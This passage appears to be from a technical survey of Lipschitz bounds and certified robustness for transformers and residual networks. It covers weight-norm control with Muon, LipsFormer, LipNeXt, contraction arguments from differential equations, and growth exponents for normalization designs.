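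The bound that uses the attention pattern limits the slope at one input, but a certified radius needs a limit at every point of the perturbation set, where the pattern may be different. For this reason, Emadi replaces $\theta$ by 1 in the theorem for tokens of limited size. Ataei proves a bound that keeps some information about the pattern. If each score stays in an interval of width at most $\Delta$, each weight stays within a factor $e^\Delta$ of its value at the midpoints of the intervals. For $\Delta = 0.1$, the weights can differ from those values by only about 11%, so the pattern at the original input is a good approximation to the pattern at nearby inputs. For $\Delta = 3$, the factor is 20. If a token has 5% of the attention at the midpoints, and its score then rises by 1.5 while all the others fall by 1.5, it ends up with about 51%.

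## Lipschitz bounds for a whole transformer

A short argument extends a bound for single layers to a whole model. If a layer $g$ has constant $K_g$ and the next layer $f$ has constant $K_f$, then

$$\|f(g(x))-f(g(x'))\| \le K_f\,\|g(x)-g(x')\| \le K_f K_g\,\|x-x'\|,$$

so the constants of successive layers multiply. When a model adds the outputs of two functions, the triangle inequality shows that their constants add. A transformer needs both rules, because each attention or feed-forward sublayer computes some $h(x)$ and adds it to the residual stream $x$. If $h$ has constant $L$, the step $x + h(x)$ has a constant of at most $1+L$.

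GPT-2 small has 24 of these steps, two in each of its 12 blocks. Even if every $h$ had a constant of only 1, the rule would give a total bound of $2^{24}$, about 17 million.

A network's true Lipschitz constant depends on which directions each step stretches, and the rule ignores this. Suppose the residual stream has two entries. If every $h$ returns its input unchanged, each step doubles the vector, and the true constant after 24 steps is $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, which equals the bound. If $h$ instead alternates between multiplying the two entries by $(1, -\tfrac12)$ and by $(-\tfrac12, 1)$, each $h$ still has a constant of 1, but each step doubles one entry and halves the other. After 24 steps the vector is back where it started, so the true constant is 1, while the bound is still about 17 million.

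A large Lipschitz bound reduces the certified radius only when the bound grows faster than the margin. The 24 steps in the doubling network multiply both its Lipschitz bound and its margins by 17 million, so its certified radius is the same as it would be without those steps.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds grows very fast with depth in standard transformers. For GPT-2 small's dimensions and weight matrices of norm 1, Emadi's theorem gives a bound of about 730,000 for the attention half of each block. The feed-forward half contributes another factor of about 317 if the feed-forward network's own constant is 1. Multiplying these factors over all 12 blocks gives a bound of about $10^{100}$. The true constant could come near this bound only if a single input were close to the worst case for every layer at once.

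### Averaging instead of adding

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), a paper on training methods, proposed a transformer whose bound does not grow with depth. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built on that design. With $N$ sublayers, each step becomes a weighted average:

$$x \;\mapsto\; \frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,h(x).$$

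The Lipschitz constant of this step is at most $1 + (L-1)/N$. If $L = 1$, the bound is 1 for any number of steps. If $L > 1$ and is the same in every sublayer, the bound for $N$ steps is at most $e^{L-1}$, however large $N$ is. With $L = 2$ and 24 sublayers, the bound is about 2.7, compared with $3^{24} \approx 3\times10^{11}$ for plain addition.

Keeping $L$ the same in every sublayer is difficult because the Lipschitz constant of attention depends on the size of its inputs. As in Emadi's theorem, size here means root-mean-square (RMS) size, and a change is measured at the position where it is largest. The new design divides the dot product of a query and a key by their dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. Each score is then an average of $d$ products of entries, so moving the query by $\delta$ changes each score by at most $\delta\|k\|$, where $\|k\|$ is the size of the largest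 key. The absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most $\delta\|k\|$, so the output moves by at most $\delta\|k\|\|v\|$, where $\|v\|$ is the size of the largest value. The same argument works for the keys. If queries, keys and values all have size at most 1, attention therefore has a constant of 1 in each of them. The residual stream feeds all three, so their constants add up to 3, and multiplying the output by $\tfrac13$ brings the total back to 1.

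If every embedding has size at most 1 and no weight matrix can enlarge a vector, then by induction activations have size at most 1 at every depth. This is because attention averages vectors within that limit, the feed-forward layer can't enlarge its input, and the weighted average of two vectors within the limit also stays within it. If the value, output or feed-forward matrices can enlarge vectors, activations may grow from layer to layer, $L$ may grow with them, and the Lipschitz bound depends on depth again.

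### Keeping the weights small during training

Ordinary training does not enforce such limits. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each weight matrix update nearly equal. The update's spectral norm (its largest singular value) is then at most the learning rate $\eta$. AdamW, the more common optimizer, has no such limit.

With Muon, even ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, guarantees a bound on the norm of each weight matrix. With decay strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, a matrix of norm $w$ has a norm of at most $(1-\lambda\eta)w + \eta$ after one step, so the norm can't grow once it reaches $1/\lambda$. With a decay of 0.1, a norm that starts below 10 stays below 10. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen et al., 2026) proves the related result that Muon with weight decay implicitly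 solves an optimization problem with a limit on spectral norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies such limits across layers to bound how fast a margin can change. With a limit of 10 for each matrix, the bound for 24 matrices in a row is $10^{24}$, so weight decay alone doesn't produce a useful certificate for a deep network.

Newhouse and colleagues therefore compared stricter methods. Spectral normalization scales down a whole matrix when its largest singular value is too large. Their method, the spectral soft cap, mostly affects the large singular values. It replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$ and adds back $\alpha$ times the cube of the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%, and one of 0.1 shrinks by 0.0003%. They prove that some $\alpha$ exactly offsets the growth that a Muon step can cause, so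 the norm never passes its limit. In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small language models, Muon reached lower loss at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW did.

For the language models, Newhouse and colleagues also had to remove every normalization layer and the function that squashes the final logits. They replaced the squared ReLU activation, whose slope grows without limit, with GeLU (a smooth variant of ReLU) divided by its maximum slope, 1.1289. After each training step, they rescaled the embeddings to size 1 and applied the weight limit to all other matrices. Without the weight limits, the same architecture diverged during training.

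### Computing the bound

The bound comes from the weight norms in two passes. The first pass finds how large activations can become. It starts from embeddings of size 1 and multiplies by the largest enlargement that each sublayer allows, which for attention comes from the value and output matrices and for a feed-forward layer from its two matrices. The second pass uses these sizes to bound the slope. If the network so far has constant $K$ and the next sublayer has constant $L$, the new constant is at most

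$$\frac{N-1}{N}K + \frac1N K L.$$

For attention, the Lipschitz bound $L$ contains the factor $\max(1, \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|))$, where $\|q\|$, $\|k\|$ and $\|v\|$ are the sizes of the largest query, key and value. Once activations can exceed size 1, this factor grows with the square of their size.

The trained models deviate slightly from the proof's assumptions. Fast approximate normalization left weight norms about 10% above their limits, so a sound bound has to use the measured norms. The web-text models also ran their matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, and the proof does not cover the rounding errors. The published formula for the feed-forward layer appears to count the division by 1.1289 twice. Correcting this would raise the smallest bound for the web-text models by about 6% and the largest by at most a factor of about 4, without changing any of the conclusions.

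### Small bounds and accurate models

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays 60% of the time. Its test loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. This shows that a transformer can have a small proven Lipschitz bound and still learn to predict text.

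The result did not carry over to web text. The models in the table have 145 million parameters and predict the next token. The last column gives the largest single activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, standard design | none | none given | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
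| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| LipsFormer, retrained | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion | 61 |

The model with a bound of 10 has a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. It assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 0.6%, and the baseline assigns 3.8%. Matching the baseline took a weight limit of 16 and four times as much training text.

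Converting these bounds into certified radii takes some care, because they measure changes in the logits by RMS size too. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, an RMS change of $\rho$ is a Euclidean change of $\sqrt V\rho$, which can shift the difference between two logits by $\sqrt{2V}\rho$. A margin $m$ and a bound $K$ therefore certify the radius

$$r = \frac{m}{K\sqrt{2V}}.$$

For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $\sqrt{2V}$ is about 316. With a margin of 2 and $K = 10^{264}$, the radius is about $6\times10^{-267}$. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{-45}$, so in practice the perturbation set contains only the original input.

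In these units, the bound of 10 with the same margin certifies a radius of only 0.0006, while two embeddings of size 1 at right angles to each other are 1.4 apart. That radius covers slight numerical noise at every position at once, but not a changed word. The Shakespeare model has only about 65 characters to choose from, so a bound of 2 and a margin of 2 certify a radius of 0.09. Newhouse and colleagues did not report margins or certified accuracy for any of their language models, so nobody knows how often these radii occur.

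### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

A rough calculation shows why the bound is so large. With every norm at 16, an attention sublayer can enlarge the residual stream by a factor of about 4.5, and a feed-forward sublayer by about 10.4. Twelve blocks can therefore enlarge it to about $10^{20}$. Attention's Lipschitz constant grows with the square of that size, so the last attention layer alone contributes a factor of about $10^{40}$. The estimate for the whole network is about $10^{274}$, which is close enough to the reported figure to identify this growth as the cause.

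In the batch that Newhouse and colleagues inspected, no activation exceeded 160, so the bound assumes a worst case far from what happens on ordinary text. If activations never exceeded size 1, the same multiplication would give about $10^{53}$, so roughly 220 of the 274 orders of magnitude come from activation sizes that never appeared. The remaining 53 come from multiplying the worst cases of separate layers and would alone make the certificate vacuous.

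So the figure of $10^{264}$ is no evidence that the model is fragile. The small activations aren't evidence that it is robust either, because they came from ordinary text, and an attacker would look for inputs that behave unusually. Activations can also stay small and still change steeply, as the attention head with tokens $(0, 10, -10)$ shows.

An attack could answer part of the question, but Newhouse and colleagues attacked only small image classifiers without attention. Of two networks with about 45% accuracy, the one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619. They also differed in their optimizer and in how training limited the weights.

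### LipsFormer

The closest earlier attempt was LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023 for image models. According to Luo and colleagues, its purpose was stable training. Qi and colleagues argued that Lipschitz continuity matters more for stability than tricks such as gradually increasing the learning rate. LipsFormer replaces layer normalization with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also computes attention scores from the angle between query and key, multiplies each sublayer's output by a small learned weight, and initializes its weight matrices with spectral norm 1.

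LipsFormer doesn't limit the weights during training, so its bound is known only afterward. Computing an angle also involves a division that needs a small positive $\epsilon$, as in layer normalization. Newhouse and colleagues found that the official code sets $\epsilon$ to zero, which may leave the model with no finite bound. They retrained it with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, so the bound for each attention layer contains the factor $1/\sqrt\epsilon = 1{,}000$, which contributes $10^{36}$ over 12 layers. The total of $10^{130}$ is in the Euclidean norm, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other bounds in the table.

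### A billion parameters without attention

A network can be large and still have a small Lipschitz constant. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one and two billion parameters whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. They left out attention because it lacks a simple Lipschitz bound.

LipNeXt consists almost entirely of operations that preserve distances. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions. It uses shifts because the paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$, which makes it a shift with a possible change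 of sign. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. The nonlinear step replaces some entries with their absolute values, which never increases a distance.

The product of these constants is exactly 1 at any depth. Multiplying them also adds little slack, because the bound uses the most that each matrix can stretch any perturbation, and an orthogonal matrix stretches all perturbations by the same factor.

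Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy at two radii on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a separate network for each radius, which is measured in the Euclidean norm over all pixel values. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the stated radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
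|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (earlier) | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet (earlier), extra synthetic images | 86 million | 0.141 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 0.141 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

A radius of 1 allows one colour value of one pixel to change from its minimum to its maximum. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, each value can change by about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image. Even so, the larger network certifies fewer than a quarter of the images at this radius.

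At the smaller radius, the network with two billion parameters beats the earlier BRONet by only half a percentage point. BRONet is more than twenty times smaller, but its training data included synthetic images. In tests on 400 of the classes, wider networks kept improving, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise certified accuracy.

It is unclear what this would mean for language. A shift always moves information by the same distance, whereas the positions attention draws from depend on the content of the text. Brau, Piras and colleagues write in their October 2026 tutorial, *Lipschitz Thinking*, that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

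### The price of a small bound

One drawback is that attention cannot focus sharply on a single token. Because queries and keys have size at most 1 and their dot product is divided by $d$, every score lies between $-1$ and $1$, so no token can get more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the most attended token gets at most about 0.7% of the attention. Many useful operations, such as copying a name from earlier in a text, seem to need far more attention on one token.

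Sharper attention need not raise the bound much, though. For one token among 1,000 to get half the attention, its score must be about 6.9 higher than the others, which is possible if the query and key matrices have norms of about 1.9. Queries and keys don't affect the size of the output, so if all other norms stay at 1, activations can't grow from layer to layer, and the bound only about doubles over 12 attention layers. By this arithmetic, the bound grows mainly when the other matrices enlarge the residual stream. Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the weight limits and the scales of the scores and logits, and relied on trial runs. Choosing these more selectively might therefore give a better trade-off than the table shows.

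Lowering the Lipschitz bound is also not enough by itself, because dividing all logits by $K$ turns any $K$-Lipschitz classifier into a 1-Lipschitz one with the same decisions and the same certified radii. Brau and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins gives certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Researchers therefore train certified image classifiers with a loss that penalizes margins below $\sqrt2K\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target radius. Such a loss is harder to justify for a language model, because several next tokens are often equally good and should not have a large margin between them.

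*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) argues that a single global bound ignores differences between directions and positions, and that training against such a loose bound limits what a transformer can learn. It instead bounds how much each input entry can affect each output entry of an attention layer, and penalizes the sum of these bounds during training. On film reviews, its version of BERT kept 85.3% accuracy under a word-replacement attack that reduced ordinary BERT to 10.3%, and it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered reviews. The 85.3% was measured against one attack and is not a certified accuracy.

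Much of the newer work on language models limits weight norms to make training easier. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* found that the largest singular values of a few matrices grow rapidly early in training, which slows training, and that Muon suppresses this growth. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) applies spectral control to a 1.7-billion-parameter dense model, an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and a 200-layer network. Over 200 layers, even a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 per layer would multiply to about 190 million.

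## Residual networks as dynamical systems: when perturbations shrink or grow

The rule that a residual step $x + f(x)$ has a constant of at most $1+L$ can never show that a perturbation shrinks, because $1+L$ is at least 1. For example, if $f(x) = -x/2$, the step halves every distance, but the rule gives a bound of 1.5 because it uses only the size of the change in $f$, not its direction. The theory of differential equations has a bound that takes direction into account.

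### A layer as one step of a differential equation

A differential equation $\dot x = f(x)$ assigns a velocity to every point, and its solutions are the paths that follow those velocities. Euler's method, the simplest way to compute such a path, repeatedly moves a short way in the direction of the current velocity:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,f(x_k).$$

With step size $h = 1$, this is the formula for a residual layer. The layer number corresponds to time, and the sublayer's output to velocity. Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto developed this view in 2017, in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, to design deep networks whose signals neither explode nor die out.

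Whether two solutions approach each other depends on the one-sided Lipschitz constant of $f$, the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\langle f(x)-f(y),\,x-y\rangle \le \lambda\,\|x-y\|^2 \quad\text{for all } x, y.$$

The one-sided Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ bounds how fast $f$ pushes two points apart, relative to the distance between them. The squared distance between two solutions changes at the rate $2\langle f(x)-f(y), x-y\rangle$, which is at most $2\lambda\|x-y\|^2$, so after time $t$ the distance is at most $e^{\lambda t}$ times its initial value. If $\lambda$ is negative, all solutions approach each other exponentially, and the system is called contractive. The ordinary Lipschitz constant $L$ gives only the bound $e^{Lt}$. For a differentiable $f$, $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, $(J+J^\top)/2$, over all points.

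The function $f(x) = -3x$ has $L = 3$ and $\lambda = -3$. The rotation $f(x_1,x_2) = (-x_2, x_1)$ has $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, because $f(x) - f(y)$ is always perpendicular to $x - y$. Solutions of $\dot{x} = f(x)$ for this rotation therefore stay at a constant distance from each other.

Residual networks take discrete steps, however, and a step can leave the path of the differential equation's solution. In the rotation, each Euler step goes along a tangent to the circle and multiplies distances by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h=1$, distances grow by a factor of 4,096 over 24 steps, although the differential equation keeps them constant.

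### How small the step has to be

Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, derives a condition under which the steps shrink perturbations too. The layers may have different functions $f_k$. Suppose that at every relevant point, the symmetric part of each layer's Jacobian $G$ has no eigenvalue above $-m$, where $m>0$, and that the norm of $G$ is at most $M$. One step turns a tiny perturbation in the direction of a unit vector $v$ into one in the direction $v + hGv$, and

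$$\|v+hGv\|^2 = 1 + 2h\,v^\top G v + h^2\|Gv\|^2 \le 1 - 2hm + h^2M^2.$$

Each layer therefore multiplies distances by at most $\sqrt{1-2hm+h^2M^2}$. The term $-2hm$ comes from the pull that brings points together, and $h^2M^2$ allows for overshooting. The factor is below 1 only if

$$h < \frac{2m}{M^2}.$$

For a network with $h=1$, $M=1$ and $m=0.6$, the factor per layer is 0.894, so 24 layers shrink every perturbation to at most 7% of its original size. Multiplying the constants $1+L = 2$ over the same layers gives an upper bound of 17 million times the original size. Knowing the direction of the change can improve a bound by eight orders of magnitude.

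The premise is hard to satisfy, though. With $h=1$, the condition becomes $M^2 < 2m$. Since $m$ can't exceed $M$, the norm of the Jacobian has to stay below 2 in every layer.

### A contraction theorem without a step size

Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, applies this theory to transformers and states a stronger result. If the same $f$ acts in every layer and has a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a one-sided constant $\lambda$, then after $n$ layers with step size $\Delta t$,

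$$\|x_n-y_n\| \le e^{\lambda n\Delta t}\,\|x_0-y_0\|.$$

The theorem is false as stated because it has no condition on the step size. With $f(x) = -3x$ and a step of 1, each layer maps $x$ to $-2x$, so distances double at every layer. According to the theorem, they should shrink by a factor of 20. Fein-Ashley sets $\Delta t = 1/N$ for a network of $N$ layers, but the theorem still fails. With $f(x) = -30x$ and 10 layers, each layer again maps $x$ to $-2x$. Distances grow by a factor of 1,024 across the network, while the theorem's bound is a factor of $e^{-30}$, about $10^{-13}$.

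The proof does restrict the step size. It shows that each layer multiplies squared distances by at most $1 + 2\lambda\Delta t + L^2\Delta t^2$, then claims this is at most $e^{2\lambda\Delta t}$ "for sufficiently small $\Delta t$". For $f(x)=-3x$, that holds up to a step of about 0.43. But the Taylor series of the exponential begins $1 + 2\lambda\Delta t + 2\lambda^2\Delta t^2$, so the inequality fails for small steps whenever $L^2 > 2\lambda^2$. If $\lambda$ is also negative, it fails for all steps.

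A spiral flow is a counterexample to the theorem, so the conclusion fails as well as the proof. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = (-x_1-3x_2,\;3x_1-x_2)$, which pulls points together and rotates them three times as strongly. Here $\lambda=-1$ and $L^2=10$, and one step of size $h$ multiplies squared distances by exactly $1-2h+10h^2$. According to the theorem, distances shrink to 0.368 of their original size over the whole network. With 4 layers they instead grow by 27%. With 10 layers they shrink to 0.59, and with 100 layers to 0.383, still slightly above 0.368. Katende's condition gives the correct threshold for this example, a step size below 0.2, or more than 5 layers.

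The repair is simple. Because $1+u \le e^u$ for every $u$, the factor in the proof gives

$$\|x_n-y_n\| \le e^{(\lambda + L^2\Delta t/2)\,n\Delta t}\,\|x_0-y_0\|,$$

which holds for every step size. The extra term $L^2\Delta t/2$ is the price of taking steps. It disappears as the number of layers goes to infinity, but a real network has a fixed number of layers.

### Whether transformers meet the premises

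Transformers add each sublayer's output with a step size of $h = 1$, but a sublayer with small outputs still amounts to a small step, because only the product $hf$ matters. The layers of trained models don't seem to be small steps, however. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model with 32 blocks. If a block were a small Euler step, its Jacobian $J$ would be close to the identity matrix $I$. They measured the size of a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The size of $J - I$ relative to $J$ fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so the block's own contribution is large everywhere and dominates in the early layers.

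Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, used smaller steps by multiplying every sublayer's output by 0.1 in GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In models that normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, this slightly improved the validation loss, from 2.89 to 2.87 in the largest model. But a small step does not make a network contractive, because if $f$ pushes points apart, it does so at every step size.

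Only the premise that each layer pulls points together fails outright. Contraction with a fixed $m>0$ would require a sublayer's outputs for two inputs to differ by at least $m$ times the distance between the inputs. With pre-normalization, the outputs stay within a fixed range however large the residual stream is, so they can't differ that much when the inputs are far enough apart.

Katende's theorem can't certify a standard pre-normalized transformer, even when restricted to a small region. Layer normalization removes the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of a token's residual stream leaves the sublayer's output unchanged. In that direction $Gv = 0$, which contradicts the requirement that $v^\top G v \le -m$ at every input. This shift is harmless because later normalization layers also remove it. But stretching the residual stream away from its mean also leaves the normalized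 vector almost unchanged. For a token of ordinary size and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, normalization responds about 100,000 times more weakly in this direction than in most others. The same is true of RMSNorm. A stretch does affect the answer, because whatever later layers add becomes smaller relative to the rest of the stream.

Measurements on Llama support the same conclusion. An eigenvalue of a Jacobian with absolute value above 1 marks a direction, or a plane, that the layer expands. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each block's Jacobian over 1,000 text samples and found such eigenvalues at every depth. They made up 17–30% of the total even in the middle blocks, where they were rarest. An average of contractions is itself a contraction, so each block must expand some perturbation for at least one sample. The measurements therefore show that the blocks aren't contractive, although measurements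 alone couldn't have proved that they were. This result holds for any way of measuring distance, provided it is the same before and after the block.

Transformers also have different weights in every layer. Katende's bound allows for this, because it multiplies one factor per layer. But Fein-Ashley's proof that a network approaches a differential equation as its depth grows requires $f$ to be the same in every layer, or at least to change slowly with depth. If $f$ changed slowly and the steps were small, the directions that one layer amplifies most would be nearly the same as the next layer's. In the three models that Fernando and Guitchounts studied, a layer's leading output directions overlapped with the next layer's leading input directions only about as much as random directions would. The differential equation is therefore better evidence about idealized networks than about these three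 models.

Some transformers meet the premises by design. The weighted average that Newhouse and colleagues use in place of plain addition can be written as

$$x + \frac1N\big(g(x)-x\big),$$

where $g$ is the sublayer. This is an Euler step of size $1/N$ with $f(x) = g(x)-x$, and if $g$ has constant $L$, the one-sided constant of $f$ is at most $L-1$. The term $-x$ supplies the pull that ordinary transformers lack. With $L = 0.5$ and 24 sublayers, distances shrink to at most 60% of their original size. The catch is that $L$ must be below 1 for every sublayer, and the web-text models that came close to ordinary accuracy had far larger constants.

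### Growth exponents

For ordinary transformers, a more modest question is how fast perturbations can grow with depth. Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, answer it with two exponents for each residual update. The growth exponent $q$ describes the size of the update, and the sensitivity exponent $\sigma$ describes its slope:

$$\|f(x)\| \le c\,\|x\|^q + b, \qquad \|J_f(x)\| \le \ell_1R^\sigma+\ell_0 \;\text{ whenever } \|x\|\le R \text{ and } R \ge 1.$$

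A function with a global Lipschitz constant has $\sigma = 0$.

The exponents can be calculated from a network's design without training it. Adding two functions gives the larger of their $q$ values, multiplying them adds the $q$ values, and composing them multiplies the $q$ values. The query-key scores are products of two linear functions, so they have $q=1+1=2$. Softmax has bounded output, so its exponent is 0, and applying it to the scores gives attention weights with $q=0\cdot 2=0$. Multiplying these weights by the value vectors, which are linear in the input, gives $q=0+1=1$. Castin and colleagues found that the slope of attention grows like $R^2$, so $\sigma=2$.

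| Sublayer | $q$ | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, no normalization | 1 | 0 |
| Gated feed-forward layer, no normalization | 2 | 1 |
| Attention, no normalization | 1 | 2 |
| Attention, input normalized for queries and keys only | 1 | 1 |
| Any of these sublayers with its whole input normalized | 0 | 0 |

A gated feed-forward layer, common in recent language models, multiplies two functions of its input, which raises its $q$ to 2. Normalizing only the queries leaves attention at $(1,2)$, because the keys can still grow.

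How the size of the residual stream then grows with depth depends on $q$. For $q<1$ it grows like a power of the depth, and for $q=0$ that growth is linear. For $q=1$ it can grow exponentially, and for $q>1$ the exponent can grow exponentially. Suppose the stream starts at size 1, the step size and $c$ are 1, and $b=0$. With $q=1$ the size can at most double at every update, so it stays below the largest 32-bit floating-point number, $3.4\times10^{38}$, for 127 updates. With $q=2$ it can go from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and it can pass that limit at the eighth update. The general formula of Gu and colleagues is somewhat looser and guarantees that the size stays below the limit for only five updates.

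Gu and colleagues bound the slope of the whole network by multiplying the factors $1 + h\|J_f\|$, using the largest Jacobian norm possible given the range of sizes the residual stream can take. The product bounds the backpropagated gradients. It also bounds how much the network can amplify a perturbation of its input, because a matrix and its transpose have the same norm. If $\sigma>0$, each layer becomes steeper as the residual stream grows. For $q=1$, the logarithm of the product then grows with the square of the depth instead of linearly.

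The next table gives the number of updates for which the bounds stay below the 32-bit limit, with $b = \ell_0 = 0$ and all other constants equal to 1 (for $\sigma=0$, the Jacobian norm is then at most 1).

| $q$ | $\sigma$ | Updates with bounded size | Updates with bounded size and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | 127 |
| 1 | 0 | 127 | 127 |
| 1 | 1 | 127 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 127 | 7 |
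| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-2 small has 24 updates, so without normalization it is too deep for the certificate. With normalization it appears to be well within the depth limit, but that limit assumes constants of 1, and real constants are larger. At 24 updates, 32-bit arithmetic allows each update a Jacobian norm of up to 39.3. With Emadi's factors of about 730,000 and 317 for the two halves of a GPT-2 block, the product exceeds the 32-bit limit at the ninth update. The exponents alone therefore don't certify any particular model, and Gu and colleagues say a quantitative guarantee also needs the coefficients.

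### Training GPT-2 without normalization

Gu and colleagues tested the classification by training three versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on web text for up to 20,000 iterations, using five random seeds for each version. All five runs without normalization diverged. Around iteration 6,750 the attention scores began to rise sharply, while the residual stream was still about as large as in the stable models. That fits a problem with $\sigma$ better than one with $q$. Normalizing only the input to the queries and keys, which lowers $\sigma$ from 2 to 1, prevented divergence in all five runs. Ordinary pre-normalization also prevented divergence in all five runs, and it reached a better validation loss.

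However, the exponents alone don't determine whether training succeeds. The version with $\sigma=1$ trained well with 24 updates, although the unit-constant certificate covers only 11. A small version of the time-series model Toto 2.0, with 10.5 million parameters, also trained well with the same exponents of 1 and 2 that accompanied divergence in GPT-2. Pre-normalization gives the best exponents in the table, but in a similar GPT-2 experiment by Kan and colleagues, one of five pre-normalized runs diverged with weight decay and three of five diverged without it. The evidence is clearer for $q>1$, since every Toto run with $q=2$ diverged and lowering $\sigma$ only delayed the divergence.

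None of this certifies that a model's answer stays the same. The certificate rules out numerical overflow, so it allows any amplification below $3.4\times10^{38}$. If a network came close to that limit and its map to the logits had a constant of 1, a margin of 2 would give a certified radius of about $4\times10^{-39}$. The exponents also do not reflect constant factors. The function $\tanh(10^6x)$ has the best possible exponents, $q=\sigma=0$, yet it rises from almost $-1$ to almost $1$ as $x$ goes from $-0.000003$ to $0.000003$.

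### Bounds on the size of the residual stream

Kan and colleagues studied how the position of the normalization layers affects the size of the residual stream. In their notation, $X_0$ holds the embeddings of $n$ tokens with $d$ entries each, and $X_D$ is the residual stream after $D$ blocks. If every sublayer normalizes its output as well as its input, a design called Peri-LN that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use, the mean absolute value of the entries of $X_D$ is at most

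$$\frac{\|X_0\|_F}{\sqrt{nd}} + 2D(\gamma_{\max}+\beta_{\max}),$$

where $\|X_0\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\gamma_{\max}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the largest learned scale and shift in the output normalizations. With 12 blocks, unit scale and no shift, the model can add at most 24 to the starting value. For pre-normalization with weight decay, they prove only the exponential bound $(1+C)^D\|X_0\|_F/\sqrt{nd}$, where $C$ depends on the strength of the weight decay.

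The contrast overstates the difference between the two designs. The exponential bound uses a fixed factor for how much normalization scales the residual stream, but that factor shrinks as the stream grows. Pre-normalized sublayers have $q=0$, so by the theorem of Gu and colleagues the stream grows at most linearly if the weights have a fixed limit. With Peri-LN, the growth rate also doesn't depend on the sizes of the weight matrices. Kan and colleagues saw slower growth in the trained GPT-2 XL than their exponential bound allows.

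A limit on size is also not a limit on distance, because two residual streams can both be small and still give different answers. Kan and colleagues do prove a theorem about distances for Peri-LN. They compare two distributions of inputs by the Wasserstein distance $W_p$, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to obtain the other. The distance between the resulting distributions of final residual streams satisfies

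$$W_p(\mu_D,\nu_D) \le 2^{(p-1)/p}\left(\hat C\,W_p(\mu_0,\nu_0) + 4D\sqrt{nd}\,\gamma_{\max}\right).$$

They describe the bound as control over the effects of noise and adversarial changes. For small perturbations it is vacuous, because its last term remains even when the two inputs are identical. With 12 blocks, 1,000 tokens of 768 entries and unit scale, that term is about 42,000. It equals the largest difference, in the Euclidean norm, that the sublayers' outputs could add up to for any two inputs. Multiplying the sublayer outputs by 0.1 makes the term ten times smaller, but not zero.

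### Measured growth in trained models

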